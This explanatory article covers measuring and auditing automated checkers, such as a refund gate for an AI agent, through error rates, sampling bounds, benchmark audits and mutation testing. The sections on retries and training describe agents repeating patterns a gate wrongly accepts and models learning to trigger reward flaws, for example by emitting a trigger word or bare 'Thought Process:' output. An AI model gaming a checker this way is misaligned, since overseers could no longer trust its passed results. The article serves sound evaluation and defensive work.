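NaN is a special value that marks the result of an invalid calculation, and Python's standard reader for JSON, a common data format, accepts it. Any test of whether NaN is greater than another number is false, so neither the R3 line nor the R4 line refuses the request. A negative amount gets through in the same way. It would do more damage after someone repairs R3, because a "refund" of −$50 would lower the running total and let the customer later claim $50 too much. With the blank date, the function gives no verdict, so the tester also has to run the payment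 software and see whether the money moves.

Look-alike strings cause many false rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers rewritten in a mathematically identical form. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on inputs it was supposed to handle. Look-alikes can also cause false accepts. For example, a checker that searches the status for "delivered" would also match "undelivered".

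A request for $600 on an $80 order with no approval breaks both R3 and R4, so a refusal shows only that at least one of the two tests works. The four rules can be broken in 15 combinations, and the tester should therefore start with the four that break a single rule. She can then add combinations where one rule affects another, such as the $900 refund split into two of $450. She should also include compliant requests. For example, the gate should accept a refund of exactly $500 on day 30 that brings the total refunded to the full sum paid, which meets three limits exactly.

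Writing more test cases does little to help if their author has misread the policy. *Verification Trap* (2026) describes an experiment that used a model's tests to choose among 64 candidate programs, where both the tests and the programs were based on the same false premise. Raising the number of tests from five to 30 left the rate of wrong choices unchanged on one benchmark and lowered it by about 2.6 percentage points on another. Models can also write tests that are too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite an attempt to repair weak tests in which 61.9% of the model-written replacements rejected the known correct solution.

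### Real outputs and disputed labels

The random part of the test set should consist of real outputs from the agent that the gate will check, because a checker's error rates depend on which model produced the outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker working without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The same checker's false accept rate was therefore 32% for the weak model and 83% for the stronger one. A stronger model's mistakes are probably more plausible and so harder to catch.

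People then have to label these outputs. Two reviewers should each give a verdict without seeing the other's or the checker's, since a reviewer who knows that the gate accepted a refund will tend to look for reasons to agree. When they differ, a third person can sort the dispute by its cause:

- One reviewer misread the record. Correct the label.
- The record lacks a fact that the rule needs. Exclude the case from the error rates, but count it, because the checker lacks the same fact.
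- The rule has two readings. Send it to the policy's owner and relabel every case that turns on the answer.

Some disputes will still be open when the report is due. Dropping them makes the checker look better than the evidence allows, so the report should give the result twice, counting the disputed requests first as compliant and then as violations. Suppose the gate refuses all 300 undisputed violations but accepts four disputed requests. The 95% upper bound on the false accept rate is about 1% if those four are compliant and about 3% if they are violations.

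The agreed labels can be wrong too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers who needed wrong answers to mathematics problems collected answers that a checker had rejected, but 16.4% of these were correct. A reviewer should therefore check the label before reporting an apparent checker error.

Using a language model to label the outputs is cheaper but can hide false accepts. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three mathematicians with doctorates re-examined solutions that an answer-matching checker had accepted. On the easiest group of problems, the mathematicians judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong, while two language models labeled 11.8% and 6.7% wrong. Some of the gap may come from solutions that reach the right answer by unsound reasoning, which the mathematicians could count as wrong. Only one mathematician read each solution, so the study doesn't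 show how often they would have disagreed with each other.

### What a clean test supports

Suppose the gate refuses every violating request in the test. Its false accept rate could still be above zero, and the size of the test determines how far above. If the true rate is p, the chance that the gate refuses n independent violating requests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

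p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With a higher rate than this, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

| Violating cases, all refused | 95% upper bound on the false accept rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

Doctors use the same rule. For a surgeon who has done n operations without a particular complication, where n is more than 30, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/n as an estimate of how high the risk could still be.

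One false accept in 300 cases raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and supporting 1% with one failure takes 473 cases. If the reviewer fixes the fault, she needs new cases to support the original 1% claim, because the first 300 have now shaped the code.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the violations the checker will meet, and neither is guaranteed. A program that refuses a request on day 45 will almost certainly refuse one on day 46, so 300 late requests may all test the same line of code. Each rule also needs its own bound. If 280 of the 300 cases break R2 and 20 break R3, the clean result gives an upper bound of about 14% on the false accept rate for R3.

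Real outputs also come in clusters. Gupta and Joshi report that checker failures among a model's eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of this. Under a standard correction for clustering, 300 outputs with that correlation carry about as much information as 64 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to almost 5%.

Finding enough violations can be the hardest part. If 2% of the agent's proposals break the policy, someone would have to label about 15,000 proposals to find 300 violations. The reviewer can instead collect proposals from a test run in which the agent works without a gate and no money moves. She can also alter real compliant requests so that each breaks one rule, but the bound then applies only to the kinds of violations she made, and the agent may produce others.

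### Why most rejections can be wrong

Low error rates do not guarantee that most rejections are right. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 refunds, 2% of them break the policy, and the gate has a false accept rate of 1% and a false reject rate of 3%.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| Compliant | 9,506 | 294 | 9,800 |
| Total | 9,508 | 492 | 10,000 |

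The checker accepts two violations, about 0.02% of the refunds it approves. But only 198 of its 492 rejections (40%) are right. The other 294 customers were entitled to their money. There are that many wrong rejections because the false reject rate, though low, applies to 49 times as many requests as the false accept rate.

The share of rejections that are correct falls as violations become rarer. If a better agent breaks the policy in only 0.2% of its proposals, the same gate makes about 319 rejections, of which 20 are correct. Employees who review the rejections would see 15 false alarms for every real violation.

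*The First Positive* (2022) gives a more extreme example from medicine, a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, every positive result is correct, but if it gives one per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% are. A trial of 13,000 people with no false alarms would be consistent with either rate.

Similarly, when most outputs are wrong, many of the accepted ones can be wrong even if the checker misses few errors. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) examined programs that a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote for two collections of programming problems, TACO and CodeContests. The public tests missed about 12% of the wrong programs for TACO and 9% for CodeContests. Yet 64.5% of the accepted TACO programs were wrong, compared with 20.7% for CodeContests. Most of this difference arose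 because TACO was harder for the model. The figures imply that about 94% of all its TACO programs were wrong, compared with 75% for CodeContests.

A report on a checker should give the false accept rate, the false reject rate and the share of outputs that violate the rules. Readers can use these figures to calculate how likely an acceptance or a rejection is to be correct, and redo the calculation if the agent changes.

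### Outputs selected to pass

The table of 10,000 refunds assumes that the agent makes one proposal per request, but many agents try again after a rejection. If the checker has an independent 1% chance of accepting each violating attempt, the chance that it accepts at least one of 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

The gate is deterministic, so an agent gets a new chance at a false accept only by changing its attempt. This offers little protection, because a 1% false accept rate may mean that the gate always accepts one kind of violation, which makes up 1% of the test set. For example, `allow_refund` always accepts a second $50 refund on an $80 order, so an agent that happens on this pattern and repeats it faces a false accept rate of 100%.

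Developers often build such retries into a system on purpose, by having a model produce many candidate answers and keeping one that a checker accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that this gives a right answer when the system picks at random among the accepted candidates. Let p be the chance that one attempt is right, f the false accept rate, r the false reject rate and N the number of attempts:

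a = p(1 − r), the chance that an attempt is right and accepted

s = a + (1 − p)f, the chance that an attempt is accepted

chance of a right answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

As N grows, the last factor approaches 1 and the result approaches a/s, the share of accepted attempts that are correct. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept at least one, but they can't raise the result above a/s.

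With the gate's error rates of 1% and 3%, a model that is right half the time has a ceiling of 99%. On a hard task where the model is right once in 100 attempts, the ceiling is 49%. After 50 attempts at that task, the system has a 31% chance of giving a right answer, a 32% chance of giving a wrong one, and a 37% chance of giving none. The checker is equally accurate in both cases, so an error rate measured on easy tasks is a poor guide to how reliable its approvals are on hard ones.

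Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how many attempts are worth making when false accepts are penalized. They let models retry short programming tasks until the code passed a limited set of tests, then ran a much larger set to check whether it was correct. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the limited tests lost between zero and eight points, and a task without a passing program scored zero. Even when computing was treated as free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models, it was zero once the penalty for a false accept exceeded the reward for a correct program.

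Rao and colleagues measured the same effect in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce at least one solution the checker accepted and at least one it rejected. The mathematicians read 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from.

| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions that people judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
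| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With samples of 100, each figure is uncertain by nine or ten percentage points, so the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large for that. The later groups contain harder problems, which would produce such a rise under the calculation above.

A checker that tests the wrong property does little to help select correct answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a trial with 512 school mathematics questions and 32 answers to each. Selecting with a perfect checker gave a correct answer for 77.2% of the questions, compared with 21.3% for a checker that looked only at format and 20.9% for a single answer chosen without a checker.

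The simplest precaution for the refund gate is to limit retries. After one refusal, the payment system can send any further request on the same order to an employee. If the shop allows retries, it should log how many attempts came before each acceptance, so that a reviewer can measure acceptances that followed a retry separately.

### Training against a checker

Training puts much more pressure on a checker than retries do. In reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, a model produces several answers to each question, a checker scores each one 1 or 0, and the training program makes answers like those scored 1 more likely. After thousands of rounds, exploiting a checker flaw that the model first hit by accident can dominate its behaviour.

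Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors, which don't depend on the content of an answer, mostly slow learning down. One theoretical analysis they cite predicts that the speed is proportional to

J = 1 − false accept rate − false reject rate

When J is 0, the checker's acceptance carries no information, so the model learns nothing. When J is below zero, training makes the model worse. A checker with the refund gate's rates has a J of 0.96, so random errors of that size would hardly matter. In experiments with random error, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed at 30%, so the formula doesn't predict every outcome.

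False accepts that the model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, researchers made the checker accept any answer that contained the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean checker. When the checker rewarded a trigger word only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another study, the reward came from a language model that tended to approve anything that opened like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

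Given these results, a false accept rate from a fixed test set is a poor guide to how often the checker will accept wrong answers during training. A flaw that affects one answer in 1,000 at the start may affect nearly all of them later. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and testing model-based checkers with deliberate attacks.

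Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents that carry out long tasks with tools. The results therefore apply to a refund gate only by analogy, and mainly if the shop uses the gate's verdicts to train its agent.

#### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows its checker's error rates, it can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. The first replaces each reward with

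corrected reward = (reward − false accept rate) / J

With a false accept rate of 1% and a false reject rate of 3%, an acceptance becomes about 1.031 and a rejection about −0.010. The average is then exactly 1 for a right answer, which the checker accepts 97% of the time, and exactly 0 for a wrong one. When J is small, though, dividing by it magnifies chance variation and can make training unstable. The second method avoids the division and needs only the false reject rate. It adjusts how much each accepted or rejected answer counts in training, so that on average the model changes in the right direction.

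Cai and colleagues estimate the false reject rate by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second, more lenient checker. A shop can do the same with employees in place of the second checker. Suppose they review a random 10% of the 492 rejected refunds, or 49, and find that 29 were compliant. Multiplying by ten gives about 290 wrongly rejected requests. Adding the 9,508 accepted refunds gives about 9,798 compliant requests in total, so the false reject rate is 290 / 9,798, or 3.0%. This treats every accepted refund as compliant, which barely changes the estimate when false accepts are rare.

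Both corrections assume that the chance of an error does not depend on the answer's content. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers can break this assumption, but report that their corrections still helped in tests where it did not hold. Gupta and Joshi describe a harder test by another group, in which the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes. The second correction failed in that test even with the true error rates. None of the studies they reviewed tested either correction against a false accept that the model can trigger at will.

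Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by training only on rejections, because a failed test proves that a program is wrong, while a program that passes may still have undiscovered faults. Their method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. With Qwen3-4B, it raised the average share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for ordinary training. The method depends on reliable rejections, but widely used checkers sometimes reject correct answers.

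### Two benchmarks that refused correct code

SWE-bench measures how well AI models fix real software. Each task gives a model a reported problem from an open-source project, and hidden tests serve as the checker, accepting or rejecting the model's code. People have reviewed these tests for false rejects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a new edition of the benchmark as human-validated. Three experts had independently examined each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

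OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that found many faults still in the benchmark. The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that the task did not. In 18.8%, they tested for features that the task never mentioned, and 5.1% had other faults.

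In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A model that fixed the problem with a function of any other name failed. Another task came from a code change that fixed three problems. The description covered only one, but the tests covered all three.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% applies to those tasks and not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, which means at least 16% of the 500 had serious faults. The figure is also not a false reject rate, which would require counting how many correct solutions the tests rejected. Because OpenAI looked only at failures, its audit could reveal false rejects but not false accepts.

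False rejects can also distort what a score measures, because when a checker rejects correct work, the outputs that pass may come from models that have already seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that was not specified in the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's published release notes.

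OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents investigated each flagged task, a researcher made the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review of the same 286 tasks, five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

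The engineers formed their own view from the task, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. The engineers and agents agreed on the type of fault in 74% of the cases the agents had categorised. They differed most over tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so automated review again found fewer false accepts than people did. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither count includes faults that the filter missed.

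*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an individual's audit of the full set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This figure covers ambiguous tasks and overly narrow tests, while OpenAI's also includes overly permissive tests, so the two are not directly comparable. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

The faults lasted partly because nobody had a reason to dispute the results. When a model fails a test, people tend to assume that the model was wrong. A shop's customers will complain about some wrongful refusals, but others will give up, and a customer who receives too much money is unlikely to report it.

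### Auditing the checker in use

A shop can't rely on complaints, so it should regularly sample both accepted and rejected refunds. The plan below assumes 10,000 requests a week, as in the earlier table.

| When | What people label | How many | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Violating requests that the generator never saw | 300 for each rule | With no false accepts, a rate below about 1% for that rule |
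| Before release | Compliant requests, including real ones | 300 | With no false rejects, a rate below about 1% |
| Every week | Accepted refunds, at random | 300 | With no violations, fewer than about 1% of accepted refunds are improper |
| Every week | Accepted refunds that carry more risk | 100 | No rate, but a better chance of finding new faults |
| Every week | Rejected refunds, at random | 100 | The share of wrong rejections, to within about ten percentage points |

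The rejected sample gives the most information for the effort. If 60 of the 100 sampled outputs are compliant, about 50% to 70% of all 492 rejections were wrong, and the false reject rate is between 2.5% and 3.5%.

A clean sample of accepted refunds is only weak evidence that the gate misses few violations. If none of the 300 sampled refunds breaks the policy, up to 1% of the 9,508 accepted refunds, or about 94, could still be improper. The gate caught 198 violations that week, so it might have missed almost a third of the total. A clean sample of 2,995 would lower that possible share to about 5%. Random sampling of accepted refunds therefore can't replace the violating cases tested before release, but it can reveal a fault that affects many refunds, such as a change in the carrier's data that makes every parcel look newly delivered. Ten weeks of clean samples would together lower the upper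 limit on improper refunds from 1% to 0.1% of those accepted, provided that neither the gate nor the agent's behaviour changed in that time.

The 100 riskier refunds should come from groups where a fault is more likely or would cost more: second refunds on an order, requests on days 29 to 31, amounts just below $500, and any refund the gate accepted after refusing an earlier attempt. Reviewers should keep these out of the random sample's figures because they would distort the estimate.

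Reviewers can label all 500 weekly cases in one pile, with the gate's verdicts hidden. This takes one person about 17 hours at two minutes per case. A second person can label a fifth of the cases to measure how often reviewers disagree. A shop with 50 refunds a week can read them all instead of sampling.

The shop should decide before the first week what it will do about a bad result. One confirmed false accept is enough to start an investigation, because a deterministic gate will have accepted every earlier request with the same fault. Once the reviewer knows the cause, she can search the logs for those requests and calculate how much money the shop has lost.

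## Planting faults to find what the tests miss

A checker can pass all its tests because it is correct, or because no test reaches the part that is wrong. Mutation testing helps a reviewer find out which. She makes a mutant, which is a copy of a program or an output with one deliberate fault, and reruns the tests. A test that detects the fault kills the mutant. If the mutant survives, she has found a fault the tests would miss.

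Coverage can't show which faults the tests miss, because a test can run a line of code without checking what the line does. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which concerns software written by AI agents, calls coverage a weak proxy for fault detection and mutation analysis a stronger criterion.

### Two places to plant a fault

A reviewer can measure the checker by planting faults in the outputs. The reviewer takes a compliant refund request, moves its date to day 31 or raises the amount above what remains on the order, and sees whether the gate refuses it. Each altered request that the gate approves is a false accept. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) applies this method to language models that judge diagrams of a software system's concepts, planting errors in the diagrams and counting how many the judges report.

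Planting faults in the checker's own code shows how well its tests protect it. The reviewer deletes the line for R4 from the gate and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they would not warn the shop if a later edit removed R4 by accident.

Evidence that a gate works correctly is little evidence that its tests would catch a fault, and vice versa. A gate may refuse every improper request today even though its tests would miss a fault introduced later. The tests may also detect every change to a gate that has implemented the policy incorrectly from the start.

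### The mutation score

The mutation score is the share of usable mutants that the tests kill:

mutation score = mutants killed / (mutants created − unusable mutants)

Unusable mutants include those that don't compile, duplicates of other mutants, and equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original. *Lecture 2*, from a software engineering course, illustrates equivalent mutants with a function that returns `a` if `a < b` and otherwise returns `b`. Changing `<` to `<=` affects which variable is returned only when `a` and `b` are equal, so the result is always the same. No test can kill this mutant, so leaving it in the denominator would lower the score of even a perfect set of tests.

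Changed outputs can be equivalent too. If the reviewer moves a request from day 10 to day 12, the request still satisfies R2, and the gate correctly accepts it.

No procedure can decide for every program whether a mutant is equivalent to the original. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) leaves equivalent mutants in the mutation score's denominator because they are usually a negligible share. That is reasonable with thousands of mutants, but with ten, one equivalent mutant caps the score at 90%.

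### Seven mutants of the refund gate

Suppose a programmer has repaired R2 and R3 in the refund function and made it refuse whenever an error occurs:

```python
def allow_refund(order, request, approvals):
    try:
        if order.status != "delivered":                            # R1
            return False
        if (request.date - order.delivered_on).days > 30:          # R2
            return False
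        if order.refunded + request.amount > order.amount_paid:    # R3
            return False
        if request.amount > 500 and request.id not in approvals:   # R4
            return False
        return True
    except Exception:
        return False
```

The reviewer starts with five tests, one compliant request and one violation of each rule. No order has an earlier refund.

| Test | Request | Right verdict |
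|---|---|---|
| A | $50 on an $80 order, day 10 | Accept |
| B | $50 on an $80 order in transit, delivery date blank | Refuse |
| C | $50 on an $80 order, day 45 | Refuse |
| D | $90 on an $80 order, day 10 | Refuse |
| E | $600 on a $700 order, day 10, no approval | Refuse |

The gate passes all five. She then makes seven mutants, each with one change.

| Change to the gate | Killed by | Test to add |
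|---|---|---|
| Delete the refusal for R1 | None | Order in transit, with tomorrow as its expected delivery date: refuse |
| Delete the refusal for R2 | C | |
| Delete the refusal for R3 | D | |
| Delete the refusal for R4 | E | |
| Change `> 30` to `>= 30` | None | $50 on day 30: accept |
| Compare only the current refund with the sum paid | None | $50 after an earlier $50 refund on an $80 order: refuse |
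| Accept after an error | None | Delivered order with a blank delivery date: refuse |

The tests catch three of the seven planted faults, a score of 43%. Three of the four they miss involve lines that the tests had already run, so a coverage report would not have flagged those lines.

The R1 survivor is the least obvious, because test B seems to cover that rule. Without the R1 refusal, subtracting the blank delivery date fails and the error handler refuses the request, so test B still passes even though the rule is missing. To kill the mutant, the reviewer needs an undelivered order that has a date in that field. If the carrier fills in an expected date before delivery, such orders exist and she adds the test. If the field is always blank until delivery, the mutant is equivalent. She removes it from the denominator and writes down why, since the reason would stop applying if the carrier changed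 its records.

With the four extra tests, the score is 100%, but the gate still accepts a refund of −$50. No mutant of the code could have revealed this, because the code has no line about negative amounts to delete or alter. Changing the amount in a compliant request to −$50 exposes the problem.

Tests can also get a perfect score when the generator has misread the rule. If it had wrongly excluded day 30 in both the gate and its tests, those tests would kill the mutant with the correct `> 30`. The reviewer can use a surviving mutant to find which request to test, but she must get the right verdict from the policy and its owner, never from what the gate currently does.

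### Deleting every refusal in a working verifier

In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) measured how many of a real checker's refusals its tests protected. Hill wrote the checker, which determines whether a bundle of evidence files supports a set of headline results. Accepted results go into a public registry.

Hill listed all 112 statements in the code that record a reason for refusal. A script disabled them one at a time. Each time, it ran the checker's 114 tests and checked whether the checker still accepted a valid bundle and refused 16 bundles with deliberate faults. If every result was still correct, the tests and bundles had failed to detect the missing refusal.

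| Stage | Refusals counted | Deletions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 112 | 37 (33%) |
| After four bug fixes, each with a new faulty bundle | 119 | 39 (33%) |
| After 75 tests aimed at individual refusals | 119 | 112 (94%) |
| Later version | 143 | 143 (100%) |

The 16 faulty bundles were meant to show that the checker could refuse, but on their own they caught only ten of the 112 deletions. They could have caught at most 16, because a bundle that breaks one rule reveals only the deletion of that rule's refusal, and a bundle that breaks several is still stopped by the remaining refusals.

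Fixing the known bugs barely helped either. The fixes added seven refusals, and the tests protected two of them. Of the original 112 refusals, the tests still protected 37. A team that adds one test per customer complaint would have the same problem, because each test only guards against the return of one fault.

The rise to 94% is less impressive than it looks because, as Hill points out, the new tests were designed to fail when particular refusals disappeared, so the score was bound to go up. Hill also built the checker, the tests and the measuring script. But the method takes little computing time, since all 143 mutants of the later version ran in under six minutes on one computer.

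That version scored 100% after Hill excluded three refusals that no bundle could trigger. An outside engineer then found that it still accepted one kind of bundle it should have refused. As with the −$50 refund, nobody had written that refusal, so it could not be deleted as a planted fault.

### Measuring a checker by the kind of fault it misses

The largest of these experiments concerns KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Its checker runs each kernel on five random inputs and accepts it if the results are close enough to those of a reference program. Developers use the verdicts to rank models and to reward them in training.

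In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) took correct kernels for 188 problems and created 10,303 mutants with fixed rules, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. They removed 1,594 that did not compile and 456 that were duplicates or changed nothing. Of the rest, they counted only the 7,384 for which they had found a valid input that gave a wrong result, so they did not have to guess which mutants were equivalent to the original kernels.

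KernelBench's checker caught 6,136 of the 7,384, or 83.1%. It missed some kinds of fault far more often than others.

| Kind of fault | Example | Faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus becomes minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Ties broken the wrong way | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Last row skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Missing wait between parallel steps | 400 | 27.8% |
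| Precision | Sums kept in a less precise format | 271 | 78.6% |

(The counts by kind add up to 7,362, slightly fewer than the stated total.)

The overall miss rate of 16.9% depends heavily on the mix of mutants. Almost half the faults are arithmetic, which the checker catches most reliably. If each kind of fault counted equally, the miss rate would be about 28%. The rate is also uncertain because 869 mutants had no demonstrated failure. If all of them were real faults, the rate would be 25.7%.

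Two causes explain many of the misses. The first is the tolerance for rounding errors. In one problem, the correct output is 393,216 numbers that sum to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, but the checker accepts errors of up to 0.01. A kernel that returns only zeros therefore passes. The second cause is that the random inputs all lie between 0 and 1. If a step that turns negative numbers into zero is deleted, the checker can't detect the change, however many such inputs it tries. Similarly, a million random refunds between $1 and $100 would never test R4.

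Choosing inputs to target the surviving mutants worked much better. With two such inputs per problem, Du and colleagues caught 98.0% of the faults. When they chose the inputs using half the mutants and tested on the other half, they still caught 94.8%, so the inputs also caught faults that weren't used to choose them.

Harsher inputs can also make a checker reject correct work. Two correct kernels may round differently, and extreme values enlarge the difference. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published recipe for testing with a very wide range of values, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. A reviewer who adds a demanding test should therefore run it on outputs known to be correct as well as on mutants.

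*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment on a tool that flags poor wording in written requirements. The researchers planted four kinds of defect in each of the tool's own 36 requirements. The tool caught all 36 escape clauses, such as "where possible and as appropriate", and all 36 cases where they had removed the acceptance criteria. It caught 17 of the 36 vague phrases, and none of the 36 cases where they had added a second obligation to the sentence.

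The result for vague phrases partly reflects how Arief and colleagues counted. They required a mutant to trigger more warnings than the original, and the misses occurred where the original had already triggered the same rule. The zero for added obligations is more informative, because the tool has a rule against combining several conditions in one statement and that rule never fired on them. The pooled result, 89 of 144 or 62%, would suggest a mediocre tool instead of one that missed every defect of one kind. Arief and colleagues chose the defects and tested their own tool, so it may also miss kinds of defects they didn't try.

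A reviewer of the refund gate should likewise report planted violations separately for each rule and each way of breaking it.

### Errors in the mutation test itself

The program that creates and scores mutants can be wrong too. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) applied mutation testing to the tests that accept or reject computer-written hardware designs. Its benchmark has 60 design tasks, and the tests for each task were required to kill at least 95% of the mutants of a correct design. At first, the tests for all 60 tasks appeared to meet this requirement.

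That result was wrong because, for 12 tasks, the program that generated the mutants left out some that Bhadra had judged equivalent by reading the code. When Bhadra ran the tests on 72 of these, the tests killed 36, so those 36 could not have been equivalent. The other 36 survived, but that does not prove they were equivalent. Without the exclusions, 49 of the 60 tasks passed.

An outside review then found that the kills counted in the score included mutants that failed to compile and some that only a separate formal check had caught. The number of passing tasks fell to 46 when the score included only mutants that the tests detected while running the design.

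The review also found that the program could report a perfect score without testing anything. If the hidden test files were missing, every mutant failed with the same setup error, and the program recorded each failure as a kill. Hill's script had a similar flaw. It once reported 119 out of 119 because two tests were already failing before it changed anything, so every mutant appeared to cause a failure. Both programs now run the original first and stop if it fails.

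A threshold can cause problems even when the count is right. With fewer than 20 mutants, a single survivor puts the score below 95%, and one of Bhadra's tasks failed with seven of eight mutants killed. Bhadra had revised the tests for ten tasks to reach the threshold, and seven of those tasks failed under the corrected count. For a gate with seven mutants, a list of survivors is more useful than a percentage.

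Bhadra also applied the method to RTLLM, a widely used hardware benchmark made by others. Of the 46 designs that could be tested, 33 had tests that killed less than 95% of the mutants, and three had tests that killed none. For two of those three, the tests missed a mutant whose main output was always the opposite of the correct one.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The main objection to mutation testing is that real mistakes may be harder to detect than a swapped symbol. The evidence from ordinary software is fairly encouraging. Just's *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* examined 357 real faults from five open-source programs and found that detecting mutants was correlated with detecting real faults, even after allowing for coverage. A mutant is coupled to a real fault, roughly, when tests able to detect the mutant also tend to detect the fault.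 Hill cites further results from that work showing that common kinds of mutant were coupled to 73% of the real faults, while 17% of the faults were not coupled to any mutant.

A later study, *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023), compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About half the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only about a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to any fault. Most of the mutants were therefore poor substitutes for the study's real faults.

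Andrews (2005) found that mutants made by fixed rules resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A reviewer who plants only subtle faults may therefore judge a set of tests too harshly.

The results may not carry over to other kinds of systems or reviewers. Ahmed (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, notes that no earlier work had systematically examined whether mutants represent real faults in deep learning. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve language models reviewed two versions of each of 42 hardware designs, one with a real bug that a language model left when writing the code and one with a planted fault. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and nine of 504 planted ones (1.8%).

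Mahmud suggests that a planted fault changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug is in code generated to look right. This difference could matter a great deal for anyone who reviews a generated checker by reading it. It would matter less for a deterministic checker, whose result doesn't depend on how plausible the code looks.

One reply to the objection is to draw weaker conclusions from the score. A surviving mutant shows a specific fault that the tests miss, whether or not a programmer would make it. Du and colleagues use their results only to compare checkers and to show particular gaps, and say that the method can't certify a kernel as correct.

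Planted faults can still be useful for ranking checkers. Hill reports that six combinations of model and prompt caught 82.4% of the planted errors overall in the experiment with diagrams. Ranking the combinations by how many planted errors they caught agreed with a manual study of their precision in 11 of 15 pairwise comparisons, though guessing would have agreed in about half.

Another reply is to plant more realistic faults. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites evidence that mutants written by language models often fail the same tests as real vulnerabilities. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a model sees the existing tests and tries to write faults they miss. Much larger test sets then help identify which of the model's mutants are real faults. The method suits a generated checker because it targets gaps in the tests the checker has already passed.

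Faults written by a model need checking as well. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares faults written by a language model with faults made by fixed rules in OpenStack, a cloud computing system. It recommends checking whether the changed program runs, whether the change stays within its intended scope, whether the tests reach the changed code, and whether the fault then has a visible effect. If a model rewrites the gate's error handler to accept requests but no test causes an error, the mutant's survival shows only that the tests never reached the handler. The reviewer should add a request that causes an error and run the tests again.

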